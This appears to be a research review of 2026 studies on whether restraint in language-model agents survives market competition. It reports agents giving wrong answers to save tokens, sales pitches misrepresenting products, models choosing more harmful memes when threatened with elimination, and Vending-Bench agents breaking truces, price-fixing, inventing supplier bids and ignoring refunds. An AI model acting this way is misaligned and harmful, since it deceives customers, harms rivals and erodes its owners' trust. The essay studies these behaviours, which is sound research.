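*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in natural selection among twenty agents that sell answers to arithmetic problems. All run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance falls below zero, the experimenters remove it. They then pick one of the five most profitable survivors, have Claude write a variation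 of its prompt, and give that to a new agent. The agents don't know the payment rule, get no feedback and have no memory, so they can't plan around the market.

One version of the market fines an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. Another ignores wrong answers but charges one unit for each token the agent writes. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A third has no money at all, and the experimenters replace two agents at random each round. These are the averages over ten runs of 25 rounds:

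| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The undesirable trait that appeared was giving wrong answers. By the end, agents in the token market did so nine times out of ten. The market didn't reward wrong answers, but it charged for tokens, and working through a long multiplication uses them. An average agent in the first round earned 100 units and paid 309, so it would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens made a profit however bad its answers were. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. In the random market, rewriting alone seemed, if anything, to make prompts more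 careful. That change could be chance, but if it was real, selection in the token market had to overcome it.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not test limits, since no agent started with a budget or a rule to follow, but the token market produced something like them. Prompts in the final rounds included "no reasoning, no steps shown" and "Silence is mandatory", which restrict what an agent may do. Competition led to these restrictions because the market charged for tokens and the restrictions saved them, so competition doesn't always push agents to use more. The same pressure could remove a different kind of limit, such as checking each purchase against the owner's wishes. If that check uses tokens, a market that charges for tokens and where no one inspects purchases will presumably favor agents that skip it.

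A customer who checked the answers would have changed the result. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who choose among language models and come to prefer those that answer factual questions correctly. In one simulation, the most accurate model, Qwen3, attracted 52% of the questions in the first half and 58% in the second. A model that guessed to save tokens would have lost its users. Arriving early also helped. When Qwen3 entered another simulation halfway through, it got only 36% of the questions in the second half. This experiment didn't vary the agents' limits either.

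### Customers who see only the sales pitch

Buyers may also judge a seller by its words, without ever receiving the product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers compared two pitches for the same product, and El and Zou trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

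Llama won about 56% of contests against its untrained version after training with the method that also taught it the customers' reasons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness did not depend on the simulated customers.

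Similar experiments with election messages and social media posts gave larger but less consistent changes. After the same kind of training, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

The instruction to be truthful is a limit, and training for success seems to have weakened it slightly. But the experiment doesn't show that misrepresenting products won customers. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any better. El and Zou also didn't train a matching model without the instruction, which would have shown how much the instruction reduced sales. And because customers never received the products, a false pitch couldn't lead to a refund or a bad review.

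Reviews helped honest sellers in one of the two markets in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026). In this market, language-model agents sell used cars through twelve accounts to twelve buyers, also language-model agents, who rate the seller after each purchase. A single deceptive agent controls some of the accounts and advertises poor cars as good ones. Even when it controlled nine of the twelve accounts, it took only 10–17% of the revenue, depending on which model the buyers used. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the deceptive accounts' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 out of 1. The comparison is somewhat biased against dishonesty because the deceptive agent had only poor cars to sell. Still, the result gives some support to the argument that agents gain by being trustworthy partners in a market where buyers can choose whom to deal with.

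### A market where harm was a bad bet

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest win for restrained agents. Its agents earn karma, a score modeled on Reddit votes, by posting memes. In each round an agent reads about a news event, picks one of several memes and chooses a forum for it. Some of the memes are harmful, such as those that contain slurs or present an invented claim about a public figure as fact. The prompt includes a warning that edgy or offensive memes have a 30% chance of being removed and that agents lose karma when this happens.

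Ten models competed in a tournament with a live leaderboard. The top five and bottom two were:

| Rank | Model | Harmful choices | Final karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 21.7% | 74,309 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 71,752 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 68,781 |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 50.0% | 54,465 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 29.2% | 53,231 |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 87.5% | 39,939 |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 91.7% | 32,465 |

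Sakib and colleagues also estimated how much karma each agent would have earned without its harmful choices. They replaced the result of each harmful choice with that agent's average result from good, harmless memes. By this estimate, nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma.

The scoring rules produced most of this result. A meme in the right forum earns six times its base score, but a harmful meme that moderators remove loses four times that score. The harmful memes have an average base score of 850, so a typical one has a 70% chance of earning 5,100 and a 30% chance of losing 3,400, for an average gain of 2,550. A typical good, harmless meme has a base score of 757 and earns 4,542. In all 98 events in the experiment, the best harmful meme was worth less on average than the best harmless one.

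With no removals, the typical harmful meme would have earned 5,100, more than the harmless one. The median removal rate at which the two earned the same was about 9%. The experimenters set the rate at 30%, so restraint was the better policy before any agent had played. The agents knew the removal rate but not the other numbers, so the tournament partly measured how well they guessed that harmful memes would earn less.

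It also measured general competence. The two Gemma models chose the most harmful memes, but they also often misread the news. Gemma3-12B, for example, took a story about the politician Nigel Farage and a thrown milkshake to be about something unrelated. The label "harmful" is also rather broad. Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of the harmful choices by hand and judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

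The experimenters did not compare agents given a rule against harmful memes with agents given no such rule. The restraint came from the models' own training. The tournament also had no selection. If the experimenters had replaced low scorers with copies of high scorers, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their market, restraint would probably have spread.

### The threat of elimination

Sakib and colleagues also tested each model alone under pressure, telling it that it was losing, had to reach 50,000 karma, and would be removed from the simulation if its balance fell too low. All ten models chose harmful memes more often than under normal conditions, with an average increase of 15 percentage points.

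To find out which part of the pressure mattered, they varied the parts separately for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B:

| What changed in the prompt | Change in harmful choices |
|---|---|
| An instruction to maximize karma aggressively | −2.0 points |
| Threatening language | −3.0 points |
| A target of 50,000 karma instead of 25,000 | −1.0 points |
| A rule that agents below the target face elimination, in calm language | +9.2 points |

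The first three changes are small enough to be chance, so telling agents to aim for more didn't noticeably weaken their restraint, but telling them that they had to reach a target to survive did. The debate over bounded agents often concentrates on how ambitious an agent's goal is, but an agent with a modest goal might still show less restraint if it has to meet a quota to stay in business.

An agent that is certain to miss its target if it plays safe can have a good reason to take a risk. Here the risk offered little gain, since even a harmful meme that stayed up typically earned only about 12% more than a harmless one. The agents didn't know that, and they may have assumed that shocking content does well.

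Self-preservation can't explain all of this behavior. The three models picked harmful memes more often, by an average of nine points, when they advised a client under the same pressure instead of playing for themselves.

Punishment didn't restore the agents' restraint. They chose harmful memes 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. Sakib and colleagues take this as evidence that removal doesn't deter. However, the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most removals, so the two figures partly describe different agents, which weakens this evidence. In a better test, raising the stated removal rate from 30% to 50% didn't reduce harmful choices. So even when a market makes restraint profitable, its agents may not become restrained unless they learn from their losses or someone replaces them.

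### A price floor among price cutters

Karten and colleagues' other market comes closest to testing a limit under competition. Five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm is a language-model agent that starts with $500, sets its own price, and pays $1 for each unit of stock and $2 a day in overhead. Each customer looks at a few firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

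Without any special instructions, and with each customer comparing three firms, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model running the firms | Bankruptcy rate | Average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

Each rate covers three runs, so 13 of the 15 Gemini firms failed, compared with none of the Claude firms. The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. After most of them went bankrupt, the survivor raised its price to more than three times its cost. The Claude firms settled on prices that let all five survive, though with thin profits. Since every firm in a run used the same model, the results don't show how a cautious Claude firm would have done against four aggressive Gemini firms.

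Karten and colleagues then turned some of the firms into "stabilizing firms", which had instructions never to sell below cost, to hold their price when rivals cut theirs, and to buy only as much stock as they expected to sell. These firms also reviewed their own best past days. Their effect depended on how many firms each customer compared.

- **One firm:** With three stabilizing firms out of five, the bankruptcy rate was 0.20 for Gemini and 0.13 for both GPT and Claude.
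- **Three firms:** With three stabilizing firms, the rate stayed above 0.80 for Gemini and GPT. When all five Gemini firms were stabilizing, it fell to 0.07.
- **Five firms:** The rate stayed above 0.65 for every model, even when all five firms were stabilizing.

Refusing to cut prices costs a firm nothing when a customer sees only that firm, because the customer will buy from it even if another is cheaper. But a customer who sees all five firms buys from the cheapest, so a firm that refuses to match that price can sell nothing all day while still paying its overhead. The restrained firms could also have undercut one another without going below cost, which may be why they failed even with no unrestrained rivals left.

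The market also made it hard to wait out a price war. The profit formula includes a daily tax of 5% of a firm's cash, which is $25 for a firm with $500. In Dutta and Radner's model, cautious firms outlasted profit maximizers by building up reserves, but the tax keeps firms in this market from saving much, whatever their owners prefer.

The bankruptcy rates combine both kinds of firm, so they don't show whether the stabilizing firms outlived the others. Karten and colleagues reported the two separately in a later experiment, in which they trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to run stabilizing firms against untrained copies of itself over 32-day periods. By the end of training, 84–99% of the stabilizing firms survived, compared with 68% of the others. Before training, none of the others had survived.

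This is the best evidence in these experiments that agents with a limit can outlast agents without one. But the stabilizing firms had also had training that their rivals lacked, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. The stabilizing firms also kept prices high enough for their rivals to survive. A firm could therefore get much of the benefit without having the limit, which may make restraint less likely to spread.

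### Truces between vending machines

Agents that can talk to each other may agree to restrain themselves. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines for a year. Each starts with $500 and can email, trade with and pay the others. Each model is instructed in its prompt to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance, so any limits on its behavior come from its training or from deals with its rivals.

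Andon Labs ran three models against each other in July 2026. According to TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with $3,200. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, when the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced Sol's profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller. Miller and colleagues worried that agents would break a shared limit in secret, but Sol broke this one almost immediately by changing a posted price.

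Opus 5 broke truces too, invented supplier bids and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Sol and Opus 5 both finished well ahead of Kimi K3, but with one round and three different models, we can't tell how much of their lead came from breaking promises and how much from running a vending machine well.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). In contrast, Andon Labs found in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but performed worse. Opus 4.8 turned down price-fixing, but apparently to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Restraint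 based on avoiding punishment might not last in a market where the agent expects none.

Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to more aggressive tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could control the rival's prices. An autobidder has no comparable way to gain power over a competitor.

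Some readers object that telling an agent to do whatever it takes invites ruthless play, as a board game does, while others think an honest agent shouldn't lie even then. Either way, Andon Labs compared different models, which may differ in more than their honesty. To measure how much honesty hurts an agent's results, it would have to run the same model with and without a rule against lying.

Restraint can harm customers, as when sellers fix prices by agreeing not to undercut each other. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which language-model agents learned to divide markets between them without an explicit agreement. It also cites work by Syrnikov and others in which only strict enforcement curbed such collusion. Most of these studies had two agents and a fixed set of permitted moves, so their results may not carry over to larger markets.

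### What decided whether restraint paid

The experiments measured different kinds of restraint, and only one of them gave some competitors a limit that others lacked.

| Experiment | Did experimenters vary a limit? | Did holding back pay? | Market rule that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, token market | No | Saving tokens paid, but careful work didn't | Agents earned the same for wrong answers |
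| El and Zou, sales pitches | No | Unclear | Customers never received the product |
| Sakib and colleagues, tournament | No | Yes | Removals made harmful memes a bad bet |
| Karten and colleagues, five firms | Yes, a price floor | Mostly when customers compared few firms | The cheapest firm in view made the sale |
| Vending-Bench Arena | No | Mixed results | Agents could break agreements |

Restraint did best when agents had to pay for the damage they caused. The meme market charged agents for harmful posts, and the arithmetic market with fines charged them for errors. The market gave agents little reason to avoid damage that fell on customers or rivals. A spending cap mostly protects the agent's owner, while a rule against lying mostly protects other people, so we expect competition to affect them differently. An owner may pay to keep a cap that prevents large losses, even if they would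 drop a rule that only helps customers.

### The missing test of spending limits

No published experiment seems to have varied spending limits among competing language-model agents and measured which ones lasted. The closest is a robustness check in *LLM eBay* (2026), which simulates a marketplace for specialized language models. The check gave each buyer a random budget between 30% and 150% of a base cost. Fewer buyers took part than when budgets were unlimited, but those who did were matched with sellers just as well. Every buyer had a budget, so capped buyers never competed with uncapped ones.

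*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) varies the budgets of seven agents to test whether they choose cheaper tools when money is short, but the agents have no rivals. In *Market-Bench* (2026), agents bid against each other for scarce stock and resell it, but all of them try to maximize profit. None of these experiments includes an agent that stops once it has enough.

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had some of the features needed for a good test of the case against limits. They kept their earnings and left copies, but they couldn't rewrite their own prompts or spend their money on anything useful. Their paper also describes an experiment by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. Those agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts, but the experiment had no population in which successful agents replaced failed ones.

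Researchers could run a direct test in a market like Qi and colleagues' by letting the agents spend what they earn and giving half of them a cap tight enough to make them pass up some profitable purchases. If software outside the agents enforced the cap and every copy inherited it, changes in the share of capped agents would show how selection affects the cap. If the cap were only a line in the prompt, which the agent or the copying process could rewrite, it could also disappear without any capped agent going bankrupt. Comparing the two versions would separate the two terms of the Price equation, selection and change during copying.
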